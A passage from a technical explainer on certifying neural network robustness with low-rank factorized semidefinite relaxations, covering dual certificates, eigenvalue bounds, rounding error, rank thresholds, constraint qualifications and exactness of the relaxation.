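2. = z₀ + ⟨S, X⟩ − Σyᵢ Gᵢ(X)
3. ≥ z₀ + ⟨S, X⟩
4. ≥ z₀ + λmin(S) · tr(X)
5. ≥ z₀ + R² · min{0, λmin(S)}.

Line 2 rearranges the formula for ⟨S, X⟩, using X(1, 1) = 1 and Hⱼ(X) = 0 for every j. Line 3 drops a term that can't be negative, because each yᵢ is at least zero and each Gᵢ(X) is at most zero. Line 4 follows from writing X as a sum of matrices qqᵀ, one for each column q of its factor. Each matrix contributes qᵀSq to ⟨S, X⟩, which is at least λmin(S)‖q‖², and the squared lengths add up to tr(X). In line 5, if λmin(S) is negative, the term λmin(S)tr(X) is smallest when tr(X) reaches its maximum, R². Otherwise the term is at least zero.

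A slack matrix S with a slightly negative eigenvalue can prove a bound only if tr(X) is limited. If tr(X) ≤ R², the bound drops by R² times the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue. Factorized solvers need this tolerance because the gradient 2SU is zero at an exact solution. S therefore has a zero eigenvalue for every linearly independent column of U, and small numerical errors can easily push one of these below zero.

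### What the slack matrix looks like

Each constraint involves at most two neighbouring layers and the constant, so most blocks of S are zero. For a network with three hidden layers, 2S has the following blocks, where Zₖ is the diagonal matrix with the entries of zₖ.

| | Constant | Input | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | s₀ | s₁ᵀ | s₂ᵀ | s₃ᵀ | s₄ᵀ |
| Input | s₁ | 2y₀I | −W₁ᵀZ₁ | 0 | 0 |
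| Layer 2 | s₂ | −Z₁W₁ | 2Z₁ | −W₂ᵀZ₂ | 0 |
| Layer 3 | s₃ | 0 | −Z₂W₂ | 2Z₂ | −W₃ᵀZ₃ |
| Layer 4 | s₄ | 0 | 0 | −Z₃W₃ | 2Z₃ |

Apart from the first row and column, the matrix is block tridiagonal. The multipliers of the linear constraints appear only in that border:

- s₁ = W₁ᵀy′₁ − 2y₀x̂ for the input.
- sₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁ᵀy′ₖ₊₁ − Zₖbₖ − yₖ − y′ₖ for a hidden layer. In the last one, the objective's weights w replace the first term.
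- s₀ = 2[w₀ + y₀(‖x̂‖² − ρ²) + Σbₖᵀy′ₖ − z₀] for the constant.

For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, S has 985 rows and about 970,000 entries, of which only about 180,000 can be nonzero. Most of these are the network's weights, scaled by multipliers. Multiplying S by a vector therefore takes about as much work as one forward and one backward pass through the network, which helps in estimating the smallest eigenvalue of S.

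The diagonal of S also restricts the multipliers. An equation's multiplier may have either sign, but a matrix with a negative diagonal entry has a negative eigenvalue. In BM, S can therefore pass the eigenvalue test only if every entry of every zₖ is nonnegative. Dathathri and colleagues write the ReLU equation as an inequality, which already requires nonnegative multipliers.

BM-Full adds one multiplier η for each ball that confines a hidden neuron. Expanding (u − c)² + ‖v‖² ≤ d² shows that η should be added to the neuron's entry of zₖ on the diagonal. The formula in Chiu and Zhang's appendix adds the ball's midpoint c instead. This looks like a misprint, since the formula's border terms are correct, but a verifier that implemented it as printed would test the wrong matrix.

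### Do multipliers exist that close the gap?

Proposition 3.1 turns multipliers into a bound, but that bound may be loose. Chiu and Zhang's Theorem 3.2 shows that if r* is the rank of the SDP's highest-rank solution, then some multipliers give a bound exactly equal to φᵣ at r = r*. A solution of rank r* is feasible for the factorized problem of that rank, so φᵣ is at most the SDP minimum. Since φᵣ is also never below that minimum, the two are equal, and multipliers that are optimal for the SDP are also optimal for the factorized problem. The same reasoning works for an SDP solution of any rank, including the lowest.

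This requires the SDP to have multipliers that reach its minimum. Chiu and Zhang state that strong duality holds here but give no separate proof. Jansson, Chaykin and Keil state the standard theorem in *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*. If the SDP is strictly feasible and its value is finite, the SDP and its dual have equal values and optimal multipliers exist. If the dual is strictly feasible and its value is finite, the values are also equal, but the theorem guarantees an optimal X instead of optimal multipliers.

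The radius R always guarantees the second half. Its multiplier μ, which can't be positive, changes the dual condition to "S − μI has no negative eigenvalue", and a sufficiently negative μ makes every eigenvalue of that matrix positive. Multipliers can therefore give bounds as close to the SDP minimum as desired, whatever the network's depth. To guarantee multipliers that reach the minimum, the theorem requires the SDP itself to be strictly feasible, a property that Ueda and colleagues found is lost in deep, narrow networks.

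A bound slightly below the minimum is usually enough, because a verifier only needs the bound to be positive. But if no multipliers attain the minimum, those whose bounds approach it must grow without limit. The entries of S then grow too, which increases the rounding errors in its eigenvalues. Theorem 3.2 is therefore reliable for networks whose SDP has an interior, but numerical problems are more likely for those without one.

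### From the solver's output to a bound

Chiu and Zhang first check that the solver has converged. The gradient of the Lagrangian must be close to zero, the constraints must hold to within a tolerance, and the factor must be shorter than R. If any check fails, the algorithm reports an error. These checks help avoid poor bounds, but the proof of Proposition 3.1 doesn't use them.

The algorithm then sets every negative inequality multiplier to zero, because line 3 of the proof fails if any yᵢ is even slightly negative. This changes S a little, but the eigenvalue is computed afterwards and so accounts for the change.

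The practical version of (BM-r) fixes u₀ = 1 instead of imposing it as a constraint, so the solver doesn't return the one remaining multiplier, z₀. Since SU = 0, multiplying the first row of S by the first column of U gives s₀ = −Σsₖᵀuₖ, and the formula for s₀ then gives z₀. An inexact z₀ doesn't affect soundness, because lowering it by δ only adds δ to the corner entry of S.

Finally, the algorithm builds S, computes its smallest eigenvalue and reports the bound if that eigenvalue is close enough to zero. Otherwise, it adds a column to U and solves again, a step called rank lifting. The published pseudocode reports z₀ + R²λmin(S) instead of z₀ + R² min(λmin(S), 0). The two are equal when SU = 0 exactly, because zero is then an eigenvalue of S. After clipping, however, the smallest eigenvalue could be slightly positive, which would make the reported bound too high, so an implementation should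 keep the minimum.

At an exact solution, z₀ equals the solver's objective value. In line 2 of the proof, ⟨S, X⟩ is zero because SU = 0, and each yᵢ Gᵢ(X) is zero because an inequality that isn't tight has a zero multiplier. The proven bound is then the objective value minus R² times the size of any negative eigenvalue.

Zhang and colleagues point out that "certified" has two meanings. In the verification literature it usually refers to a valid bound from a relaxation, while in work on factorization it means that U is a proven global minimizer of the SDP. Proving robustness requires only a valid bound. If the objective value is 0.5 and the eigenvalue term subtracts 0.2, the resulting bound of 0.3 proves robustness even though U may not be optimal. A negative eigenvalue doesn't always show that U is suboptimal, because when several sets of multipliers fit the same U, another set may pass the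 test.

### Finishing the one-neuron example

For the neuron from the previous section, with input centre −0.6 and radius 1, the SDP's largest output was 5/12. To obtain the same limit from multipliers, treat the problem as minimizing the negative output. Let t, a and b be the entries of a test vector for the constant, the input and the output. Both linear ReLU constraints are slack at the rank-2 solution, so their multipliers are zero, and S is the quadratic form

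−bt + y₀(a² + 1.2at − 0.64t²) + z₁(b² − ab) − z₀t².

The equation SU = 0 determines the three multipliers. The output's row of S times the value column of U, (1, 7/30, 5/12), gives −1/2 + z₁(5/12 − 7/60) = 0, so z₁ = 5/3. The input's row times the spread column, (0, √11/6, √11/12), gives y₀ = z₁/4 = 5/12. The constant's row times the value column then gives z₀ = −5/12. With these numbers, the quadratic form becomes

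(5/3)(a/2 − b + 0.3t)².

A square is never negative, so S has no negative eigenvalue and R does not affect the bound. The bound on the negative output is −5/12, which matches the rank-2 solution.

At rank 1 the solver finds the true answer, an output of 0.4 at input 0.4, but the same procedure fails to prove it. At that point the first-order conditions force y₀ = 1/2 and z₁ ≥ 5/2. The form then contains a²/2 − z₁ab + z₁b², which is negative for some a and b whenever z₁ exceeds 2. With z₁ = 5/2, the smallest eigenvalue is about −0.129. In a real run of this neuron, 1 + a² + b² is at most 1 + 1.6² = 3.56, and with R² = 3.56 the multipliers prove only that the output stays below about 0.86. No multipliers for this SDP can prove a bound of 0.4, because the SDP allows 5/12.

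### How large R has to be

When S has a negative eigenvalue, the bound's validity depends on R. Chiu and Zhang assume that R is large enough for the SDP's solution to lie strictly inside the radius, but they don't give a value. A weaker condition is enough to prove a bound for the network. The true worst-case run gives a matrix X = vvᵀ, where v contains the constant 1, the inputs and all the hidden activations. The five lines apply to this X if its trace is at most R², so R is large enough if R² exceeds 1 plus the sum of squares of all inputs and activations for every allowed input.

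Preactivation bounds establish that R is large enough to cover the true worst-case input, since a ReLU whose preactivation is at most h adds at most max{h, 0}² to the factor's squared length. The algorithm's check that the solver's own factor is shorter than R doesn't establish this, because the true worst-case input may be elsewhere and produce larger activations. BM otherwise works without preactivation bounds but requires them here, though crude ones from interval arithmetic are enough.

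In an invented but not extreme example, a network has 784 input pixels with values between 0 and 1 and 200 hidden neurons whose outputs are provably at most 5, so R² = 1 + 784 + 200 × 5² = 5,785. A smallest eigenvalue of −10⁻⁶ then lowers the bound by about 0.006. One of −10⁻⁴ lowers it by 0.58, which could easily leave an otherwise provable image undecided.

Choosing a very large R for safety has the same effect. Suppose a solver returns the multipliers of the one-neuron example to only two decimals: y₀ = 0.42, z₁ = 1.67 and z₀ = −0.42. The smallest eigenvalue of S becomes about −0.00006. The multipliers still prove that the output is at most 0.4202 if R² = 3.56, but only that it is at most about 1.04 if R² = 10,000.

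Dathathri and colleagues use the same eigenvalue penalty in a solver that works entirely on the dual problem. They compute bounds on every activation and use them to rescale the activations to lie between −1 and 1. For N activations, the trace of vvᵀ is then at most N + 1, which replaces R². The size limit in their proof is therefore explicit, and no neuron with an unusually large range dominates it.

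Jansson and colleagues prove a similar bound for SDPs in general. They limit the largest eigenvalue of X instead of its trace, and multiply the error in S by that limit and by the number of rows. If a verifier can bound only the trace, Chiu and Zhang's error term is smaller by a factor equal to the number of rows, which is 985 in the MNIST example. Jansson and colleagues advise against unreasonably large limits because they loosen the bound. When no sensible limit is available, their algorithm shifts the objective slightly and solves the SDP again, until S provably has no negative eigenvalue. The bound then doesn't need R, but finding it may take several solves.

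### Rounding errors

Proposition 3.1 refers to the exact smallest eigenvalue of S, but a computer returns an approximation. During their search, Dathathri and colleagues use the Lanczos algorithm, which estimates the eigenvalue from repeated products of the matrix with a vector and takes about 0.2 seconds per iteration on a large convolutional network. In exact arithmetic, the estimate is never below the true smallest eigenvalue, so any error makes the bound too optimistic. For the final bound, they switch to a full eigendecomposition, which takes about 5 minutes.

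A full eigendecomposition in ordinary floating-point arithmetic is far more reliable but still isn't a formal proof. Interval arithmetic can provide one. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds them outwards, so the exact result always lies between them. For example, we can add a small δ to the diagonal of S and compute an approximate factorization LLᵀ of the result. Whatever L is, LLᵀ has no negative eigenvalue, for the same reason that UUᵀ has none. If we verify with interval arithmetic that the absolute values in each row of S + δI − LLᵀ add up to at most e, then no eigenvalue of S is below −(δ + e). Using −(δ + e) in Proposition 3.1 gives a rigorous bound, provided that S, z₀ and R are also computed with interval arithmetic.

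*VSDP* (Härter, Jansson and Lange, 2012) describes a MATLAB package for this kind of check. The package computes bounds on an SDP's optimal value that account for all rounding errors. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) describes computing such bounds from the approximate output of any solver, so a factorized solver could in principle supply the multipliers. For problems without a strict interior, *Termination and Verification for Ill-Posed Semidefinite Programming Problems* (Jansson, 2005) bases verified bounds on the condition that solutions are bounded. R plays a similar role in the verification problem. Chiu and Zhang's code is also in MATLAB, but they describe no rigorous eigenvalue step of this kind.

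Such a step would probably change few results. *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming* (2016), which applied VSDP to the Lorenz equations, a simple model of chaotic motion, explains that the resulting bounds can be very tight but never perfectly sharp. In verification, a slight loss matters only when the margin is almost zero. Running time is a bigger concern. Jansson and colleagues call the extra work negligible compared with solving the SDP, but they are referring to standard solvers. Bounding the eigenvalue takes on the order of n³ operations for a matrix with n rows, and factorization is meant to avoid that growth. However, this computation is needed only once per attempted proof, not at every step of the solve.

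Even a rigorous bound on the SDP applies only to the network in exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds. Floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms, so the same weights can give different scores on different hardware. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers that are sound for the full-precision model therefore have the wrong target. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding error to find inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims, and to build networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results. A factorized verifier that accepts any positive margin has the same weakness. It could instead require the margin to exceed a proven upper bound on the deployed network's rounding error.

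## When does the solver reach the best bound?

No multipliers can prove a bound above the SDP minimum, so a factorized verifier's bound is the best possible when it equals that minimum. The bound falls short if the solver stops at a point whose objective value is above the SDP minimum, or if it finds an optimal factor but returns multipliers that don't prove it optimal. The general theory of the factorization mostly concerns the first problem, and it requires more columns than verifiers use in practice. Chiu and Zhang's theorems work at low rank and cover the multipliers too, but they assume a condition that fails at the network's true worst case, which is the point a solver should find when the relaxation is exact.

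### The rank threshold

The Barvinok-Pataki bound guarantees that an SDP with p constraints has a solution that can be factored using r columns once r(r + 1)/2 ≥ p, but a local solver may fail to find it. In 2005 Burer and Monteiro argued that every local minimum is global once r(r + 1)/2 exceeds p, except that bad local minima can occur where the objective is constant along a flat piece of the feasible set. They didn't discuss how often this happens.

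Boumal, Voroninski and Bandeira (2016), in *The non-convex Burer–Monteiro approach works on smooth semidefinite programs*, showed that for a large class of SDPs it almost never does. Their theorem concerns second-order critical points, which are the points a good local solver can reach. At such a point there are multipliers with SU = 0, and ⟨S, DDᵀ⟩ ≥ 0 for every change D to the factor that keeps the constraints satisfied to first order. The theorem makes three assumptions:

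- Every constraint is an equality.
- The feasible set of the SDP is compact (closed and bounded).
- The matrices A₁U, …, AₚU are linearly independent at every feasible U.

If r(r + 1)/2 > p, for almost every cost matrix C, every second-order critical point U is globally optimal and UUᵀ solves the SDP. "Almost every" means that a randomly drawn C has probability zero of being an exception. The paper originally assumed only that the feasible factors form a smooth surface, and the researchers added the linear independence assumption in an April 2018 correction. Their longer paper, *Deterministic guarantees for Burer-Monteiro factorizations of smooth semidefinite programs* (2018), also allows linearly dependent matrices if their span has the same dimension everywhere near the feasible set.

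*On the Burer-Monteiro method for general semidefinite programs* (Cifuentes, 2019) gives a short proof that also works for inequality constraints. If the columns of U are linearly dependent, then Ug = 0 for some nonzero vector g. For any vector q, the change D = qgᵀ gives UDᵀ = 0 and leaves the constraints satisfied to first order. The second-order condition then gives ‖g‖² · qᵀSq ≥ 0. This holds for every q, so S has no negative eigenvalue and U is optimal.

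At a bad point, the columns of U must therefore be linearly independent. Since SU = 0, S has rank at most N − r, where N is the number of rows of X. The cost matrix C is S plus a combination of the constraint matrices. Symmetric matrices of rank at most N − r form a set of dimension N(N + 1)/2 − r(r + 1)/2, and the combination adds at most p dimensions. If r(r + 1)/2 > p, the total is less than N(N + 1)/2, the dimension of the space of all symmetric matrices, so almost no C has this form.

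With inequalities, p becomes the largest number of independent constraints that can hold with equality at once. Cifuentes doesn't require the constraint gradients to be independent, but warns that without a condition like this, a local minimum may not be a critical point. In their appendix, Chiu and Zhang give the example of minimizing x subject to x² ≤ 0. Only x = 0 is feasible, so it is the minimum. But the constraint's gradient is zero there, so no multiplier can balance the objective's gradient of 1.

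### Fewer columns, and exceptional costs

Many SDPs have solutions of much lower rank than the threshold, but a factorization with only a few columns can still get stuck in a bad local minimum. *Rank optimality for the Burer-Monteiro factorization* (Waldspurger and Waters, 2018) lowers the threshold slightly, to r(r + 1)/2 + r > p, and proves that little further improvement is possible. Suppose r(r + 1)/2 + rk ≤ p and the constraints, again all equalities, meet some regularity conditions. Then there is a set of cost matrices, which a random draw has a nonzero chance of hitting, for which the SDP has a unique solution of rank k but the factorized problem has a bad local minimum. This holds even for k = 1, where the condition covers every r that fails to meet the lowered threshold.

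Waldspurger and Waters also acknowledge that local solvers do much better than this in practice. In many applications, the solvers seem to succeed as soon as r is slightly larger than the rank of the solution.

The method can fail for some cost matrices even above the threshold (O'Carroll, Srinivas and Vijayaraghavan, *The Burer-Monteiro SDP method can fail even above the Barvinok-Pataki bound*, 2022). A guarantee for every cost matrix can require far more columns. For the maximum-cut SDP on n vertices, Boumal and colleagues cite such a guarantee when r exceeds n/2, whereas about √(2n) columns are enough for almost every cost matrix.

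Extra columns can also help for a reason unrelated to the number of constraints. In *Improved Global Guarantees for the Nonconvex Burer–Monteiro Factorization via Rank Overparameterization* (2022), Zhang considers a smooth objective over positive semidefinite matrices, with no other constraints, whose curvature always lies between μ and L. If the solution has rank k, any number of columns r > ¼(L/μ − 1)²k ensures that local optimization reaches it from every starting point. With L/μ = 5, r must exceed 4k. The theorem does not help with verification because the verification objective is linear, which makes μ zero, so the formula gives no finite rank.

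### What carries over to verification

For a network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, the basic SDP relaxation has 602 constraints. The threshold is r = 35, because 34 × 35/2 = 595 is below 602 and 35 × 36/2 = 630 is above it. Waldspurger and Waters's improvement lowers the threshold to 34. Chiu and Zhang report that they never needed more than 10 columns to reduce the duality gap to about 10⁻⁸. With 10 columns, the factor has about 49 times fewer entries than the symmetric matrix. At the threshold it would have about 14 times fewer, and Chiu and Zhang consider much of the advantage lost at that size. Their MNIST version also puts a lower and an upper limit on every pixel. Counting these limits raises the number of constraints to 2,170 and the threshold to 66.

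None of these thresholds guarantees anything for verification. Of the 602 constraints, 401 are inequalities, so the theorems of Boumal and colleagues and of Waldspurger and Waters don't apply. Cifuentes's theorem allows inequalities and gives a more favourable count. At a point where no preactivation value is zero, each ReLU has at most two active constraints, so at most 402 constraints are active and 28 columns would pass the dimension count.

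Cifuentes's theorem does not cover the cost matrices used in verification. It leaves out any cost matrix C that equals a matrix of rank at most N − r plus a combination of constraint matrices. In verification, C has nonzero entries only in the row and column of the constant, so its rank is at most two, which is within N − r for every useful r. This rank argument isn't in any of the papers. It shows that the theorem can't rule out bad points, not that they exist. Cifuentes also gives a version for a fixed cost and random constraints, but it requires C to have rank above N − r, and ReLU constraints are far from random.

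A verifier could add a small random matrix E to C. Boumal and colleagues point out that the perturbed matrix is acceptable with probability one. If no eigenvalue of E exceeds ε in absolute value, the SDP minimum moves by at most εR², because the trace of X is at most R². But a dense E would fill in the zero blocks of S that make computations with S fast. A tiny perturbation would also leave points that are almost critical, and a solver with finite accuracy could still stop at one.

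A bad point could leave a verifier unable to decide an image, but it would never lead to a false proof. The general theory doesn't explain the low ranks that Chiu and Zhang observed in their experiments.

### Linear independence at a ReLU

The linear independence constraint qualification (LICQ) requires the gradients of the active constraints, those that hold with equality, to be linearly independent. Every local minimum then has exactly one set of Lagrange multipliers. Chiu and Zhang call LICQ highly restrictive and difficult to verify in practice, and note that much earlier work on factorization assumed it. For neural network verification, they derive LICQ from a condition on each neuron.

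The nonzero preactivation condition (NPCQ) requires both the value z and the spread s of every preactivation to be nonzero. Chiu and Zhang prove that NPCQ implies LICQ (Lemma E.2), so the multipliers exist and are unique at every first-order optimal point (Lemma 4.2).

The proof starts with one ReLU, whose output has value u and spread v. With respect to (u, v), the constraints u ≥ 0 and u ≥ z both have gradient (1, 0). The ReLU equation has gradient (2u − z, 2v − s), which points outwards from the centre of the sphere and has the same length as (z, s). Since z isn't zero, u can't equal both 0 and z, so at most one of the linear constraints is active.

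If neither inequality is active, only the equation remains, and its gradient isn't zero. If one is active, then u(u − z) = 0, so the equation reduces to ⟨v, v − s⟩ = 0. Expanding ‖2v − s‖² then gives ‖2v − s‖ = ‖s‖, which isn't zero. The equation's gradient therefore has a nonzero spread component, 2v − s, so it is independent of the active inequality's gradient, (1, 0), which has no spread component.

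For a whole network, we apply the argument one layer at a time, starting from the last hidden layer. No later constraint involves that layer's outputs, so its constraints can't be part of any linear dependence. Once they are removed, the same reasoning applies to the layer before, and so on back to the input. The input limit comes last, and when it is active its gradient has length 2ρ.

The spread condition is also necessary for LICQ, although Chiu and Zhang don't discuss this. If even one preactivation has no spread (s = 0), the sphere's diameter lies along the value axis, and the linear constraints force the output to be max{0, z} with no spread. The gradient of the ReLU equation is then a multiple of an active linear constraint's gradient, or zero if z = 0, so LICQ fails.

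### From unique multipliers to a certificate

Chiu and Zhang's Theorem 4.3 shows that if a globally optimal factor satisfies NPCQ and the rank r is at least that of the SDP's highest-rank solution, the multipliers that the solver returns prove a bound equal to the SDP minimum. If the SDP has optimal multipliers, they satisfy the first-order conditions at every factor U for which UUᵀ solves the SDP. By LICQ, only one set of multipliers satisfies those conditions at the solver's factor, so the solver's multipliers are the optimal ones. The same reasoning works whenever r is at least the rank of the SDP's lowest-rank solution.

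Theorem 4.4 covers the case where the test fails. Suppose the solver stops at a first-order optimal point that satisfies NPCQ and lies strictly inside the radius R, and the smallest eigenvalue of S is −γ < 0. The solver may have no way to improve with r columns, but adding one more column gives it a path along which every constraint holds and the objective falls by about γt² after a step of size t.

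The new column comes from a unit eigenvector of S for the eigenvalue −γ. Write ξ₀ for its entry at the constant and ξₖ for its entries at layer k. The constant must have no spread, so the new column has a zero there and the entries

t(ξₖ − ξ₀uₖ)

at layer k. Subtracting ξ₀ times the value column doesn't change the curvature, because S times any column of U is zero. (The published theorem and Algorithm 1 have a plus sign here. The proof has the minus sign, which is correct.) The new column violates the constraints by an amount of order t², and LICQ ensures that equally small corrections to the other entries can repair them.

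Chiu and Zhang's Algorithm 1 turns this into a procedure:

1. Choose a rank r of at least 2 and solve the factorized problem. The practical version starts from a PGD attack, with small random spreads and all multipliers at zero.
2. Check that the solver has reached a feasible, first-order optimal point inside the radius R. If it hasn't, stop with an error.
3. Set negative inequality multipliers to zero, form S and compute its smallest eigenvalue. If it is close enough to zero, report the proven bound.
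4. Otherwise, append the new column with a small fixed step ε in place of t. Increase r by one and return to step 1, starting from the lifted factor and the old multipliers.

In step 4, the algorithm moves in a straight line and leaves the solver to repair the constraints.

This is a version of the Riemannian staircase that Boumal and colleagues describe for smooth SDPs. Their solver moves along the curved surface of feasible factors, and each step of the staircase adds a column to the factor. In the worst case, the staircase ends when the factor has one more column than rows. Its columns must then be linearly dependent, so every second-order critical point is optimal. For the MNIST network above, the factor would have 986 columns and twice as many variables as the original SDP.

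### When every spread is zero

If the relaxation is exact, the true worst-case input gives an optimal factor with no spread, so NPCQ and LICQ fail at every ReLU. Theorem 4.3 then gives no guarantee about the solver's multipliers. Zhang's 2020 result suggests this can matter most for networks with one hidden layer, where the SDP is generally exact.

A single ReLU shows what can go wrong. This calculation, like the earlier one-neuron examples, isn't from a published paper. The input has radius 1, and we minimize the negative of the output. As before, y₀ is the multiplier for the input limit and z₁ is the multiplier for the ReLU equation. Let y′ be the multiplier for the constraint that the output is at least the input.

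Put the centre at −0.4, so the input ranges from −1.4 to 0.6. The largest true output is 0.6, and the SDP's maximum is also 0.6, so the relaxation is exact. At that point, the first-order conditions are

−1 + 0.6z₁ − y′ = 0 and 2y₀ − 0.6z₁ + y′ = 0.

Adding them gives y₀ = 1/2. Since y′ = 0.6z₁ − 1 can't be negative, z₁ must be at least 5/3, but nothing limits it from above. The eigenvalue test does. Because SU = 0, S has no negative eigenvalue exactly when its part for the input a and output b,

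a²/2 − z₁ab + z₁b²,

is never negative, and that requires z₁ ≤ 2. Every z₁ from 5/3 up satisfies the first-order conditions, but only those between 5/3 and 2 prove that the factor is optimal.

Moving the centre to −0.6 gives the neuron from the previous section, for which the SDP isn't exact. Its rank-one point, with input and output both 0.4, requires z₁ ≥ 5/2, so no multipliers pass the test. The table compares the two points, and its last row shows the largest output after we add a small spread t to the input in a new column.

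| | Centre −0.4 | Centre −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest true output | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Largest output in the SDP | 0.6 | 5/12, about 0.417 |
| First-order conditions hold for | z₁ ≥ 5/3 | z₁ ≥ 5/2 |
| S has no negative eigenvalue for | 5/3 ≤ z₁ ≤ 2 | no z₁ |
| Output after adding spread t | about 0.6 − t²/12 | about 0.4 + t²/8 |

At centre −0.6, rank lifting works even though Theorem 4.4 doesn't cover this point. The new column improves the objective by about t²/8, and the solver can continue to the SDP's optimum at 5/12.

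At centre −0.4, the test may fail even when adding a column can't help. Suppose the solver returns z₁ = 3, which gives y′ = 0.8. Based on the curvature of S alone, an input spread of t and an output spread of t/2 would raise the output by t²/4. But the ReLU equation also makes the output value exceed the input value by about 0.42t². Multiplying that difference by y′ gives a penalty of t²/3, which the curvature of S leaves out. The net effect is a loss of t²/12, so the algorithm would add a column without improving the result.

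The bound from these multipliers is valid but almost useless. The smallest eigenvalue of S is about −0.322, and R² = 2.96 covers every real run of this neuron. The resulting upper bound on the output is about 1.55, while the true maximum is 0.6.

For this neuron, using the smallest z₁ that the first-order conditions allow fixes the problem. In a network, each ReLU without spread can add another such free multiplier, and the best value for one may depend on the others. Zhang and colleagues point out that searching all valid multipliers for a certificate is generally about as hard as solving the original SDP.

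Chiu and Zhang don't report how often their solver runs into this. It is probably rarer with several hidden layers, because the basic SDP relaxation is then usually loose and its solutions have some spread. Because the initial spreads are random, Knitro also approaches a point with V = 0 gradually instead of starting there. But as the spreads shrink, the constraint gradients become almost linearly dependent, and small errors in the solution can change the multipliers considerably.

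### The "polynomial time" claim

Chiu and Zhang state in their abstract that off-the-shelf local optimization can achieve and certify global optimality "in polynomial time", meaning the number of operations grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size. In the body of the paper, they add the assumption that the solver doesn't get stuck at the corner of a ReLU, which they compare to the assumption behind training ReLU networks by gradient descent. The comparison fits the condition that z isn't zero, since the corner of a ReLU is at z = 0. But it doesn't cover the condition on the spread, which has no counterpart in ordinary training and fails at the best possible solution when the relaxation is exact.

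Chiu and Zhang prove that, for any stopping point that satisfies NPCQ, either its multipliers certify it as optimal or there is a direction of improvement at the next rank. They also correctly observe that the factorized problem is no longer NP-hard once r is large enough for its minimum to equal the SDP minimum. But interior-point methods already compute the SDP minimum in polynomial time under standard conditions, so this observation doesn't show that a local solver working on U does too.

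Proving that would require showing that Knitro reaches an accurate first-order point from any start in polynomially many operations. Algorithm 1 instead returns an error when Knitro doesn't reach one. The proof would also have to show that each lift improves the objective by at least a known positive amount. Theorem 4.4 guarantees improvement only for sufficiently small t, and the usable step may shrink as the gradients approach linear dependence. Finally, the proof would have to limit the number of lifts enough to keep the factor thin.

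The same difficulties limited the general theory. For smooth SDPs with only equality constraints, Boumal and colleagues cite a solver that reaches an approximate second-order point in a number of steps polynomial in the inverse of the tolerances. But they could guarantee in advance that such points are nearly optimal only when the factor has more columns than rows. Cifuentes and Moitra (*Polynomial time guarantees for the Burer-Monteiro method*, 2019) explain that earlier analyses either assumed exactly critical points or ignored how to find an approximately feasible one.

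Cifuentes and Moitra proved a polynomial-time guarantee for r slightly above √(2p), under compactness and smoothness assumptions and after small random changes to the objective and the constraints. Cifuentes hoped that the techniques in his own note on general SDPs would lead to polynomial-time guarantees for arbitrary SDPs, including those with inequalities. Even then, randomly changing the constraints would be a problem for verification, because they encode the trained network. The resulting bound would be for a different problem, and a verifier would have to prove how far it can be from the original bound.

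## How well has it worked on the basic semidefinite relaxation?

Two sets of experiments have tested the factorization on the basic SDP relaxation. In 2020, Zhang used a rank-2 factor to find out when the relaxation is exact. On a convolutional network, it was exact for one hidden layer and never for more. In 2023, Chiu and Zhang counted how many images a factorized verifier can prove robust. On a network with two hidden layers and a Euclidean limit on the input, the verifier proved robustness for nearly every image that an attack couldn't break. The two results are consistent because a relaxation can underestimate the margin and still give a positive bound.

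### An attack with a target

Zhang's version of the attack problem minimizes a distance instead of the correct class's lead. It asks for the input closest to the image x̂ that makes the wrong class score at least as high as the correct one. This problem is hard to analyse directly, so Zhang replaces the condition on the scores with a target g for the last hidden layer:

minimize ‖x − x̂‖ over all x with ‖f(x) − g‖ ≤ τ,

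where f(x) is the last hidden layer's output and τ is a tolerance. The original condition allows every output on one side of a flat boundary, and a very large ball looks flat near any point on its surface. If g moves away as τ grows, the target problem therefore turns into the original one.

If the SDP is exact for the original attack problem, it is also exact for the target problem in the limit of large τ, but the converse can fail. Proving that the SDP is exact for some targets therefore does not prove that it finds the true robustness margin.

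### A hyperbola behind one neuron

With a single ReLU, x̂ and g are numbers and geometry gives the whole answer. In the relaxation, the input is a vector **x** with a value and a spread, and the target is the point (g, 0), which has no spread. The output has to lie in the filled-in spherical cap described earlier, whose sphere has centre **x**/2 and radius ‖**x**‖/2. When the target lies above the cap, the distance from the target to the nearest output is therefore

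‖(g, 0) − **x**/2‖ − ‖**x**‖/2.

The relaxation accepts **x** if this distance is at most τ. Doubling both sides gives

‖**x** − (2g, 0)‖ − ‖**x**‖ ≤ 2τ.

A hyperbola is a curve on which the distances to two fixed points, its foci, differ by a constant. The boundary of the accepted inputs is therefore one branch of a hyperbola with foci at (0, 0) and (2g, 0). For τ < g, this branch crosses the value axis at g − τ, which is also the smallest input that brings a real ReLU's output within τ of g.

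The SDP's minimum is the distance from (x̂, 0) to the nearest accepted vector. If x̂ is below g − τ, the branch curves around x̂. When x̂ is close to the crossing point, that point is nearest, so the solution has no spread and the relaxation is exact. When x̂ is farther away, some point on the side of the branch is nearer, and the SDP underestimates the distance.

Zhang proves that the change happens at g − x̂ = g²/τ, and that the relaxation is exact only if g − x̂ is smaller. The textbook formula for the curvature of a hyperbola gives the same result. The branch's radius of curvature at the crossing point is (g² − τ²)/τ, and the crossing point is the nearest point to x̂ as long as the distance between them is at most this radius.

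For g = 1 and x̂ = −1, the relaxation is exact when τ is below 1/2 and loose from 1/2 up to 1. Once τ reaches 1, an output of zero is close enough to the target, so the attacker doesn't have to change the input and the SDP correctly returns a distance of zero. Zhang's theorem gives the same pattern for any single neuron that starts in its off state, with the relaxation exact for small and large tolerances and loose in between.

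### From one neuron to one layer

For a whole layer, each neuron has its own hyperbola, and the SDP projects the image onto the region that satisfies all of them. Zhang has no closed-form answer for every case, but proves that the relaxation is exact under two conditions. Let W be the layer's weight matrix, let gₘᵢₙ be the smallest entry of the target, and let

κ = ‖W‖² · ‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞,

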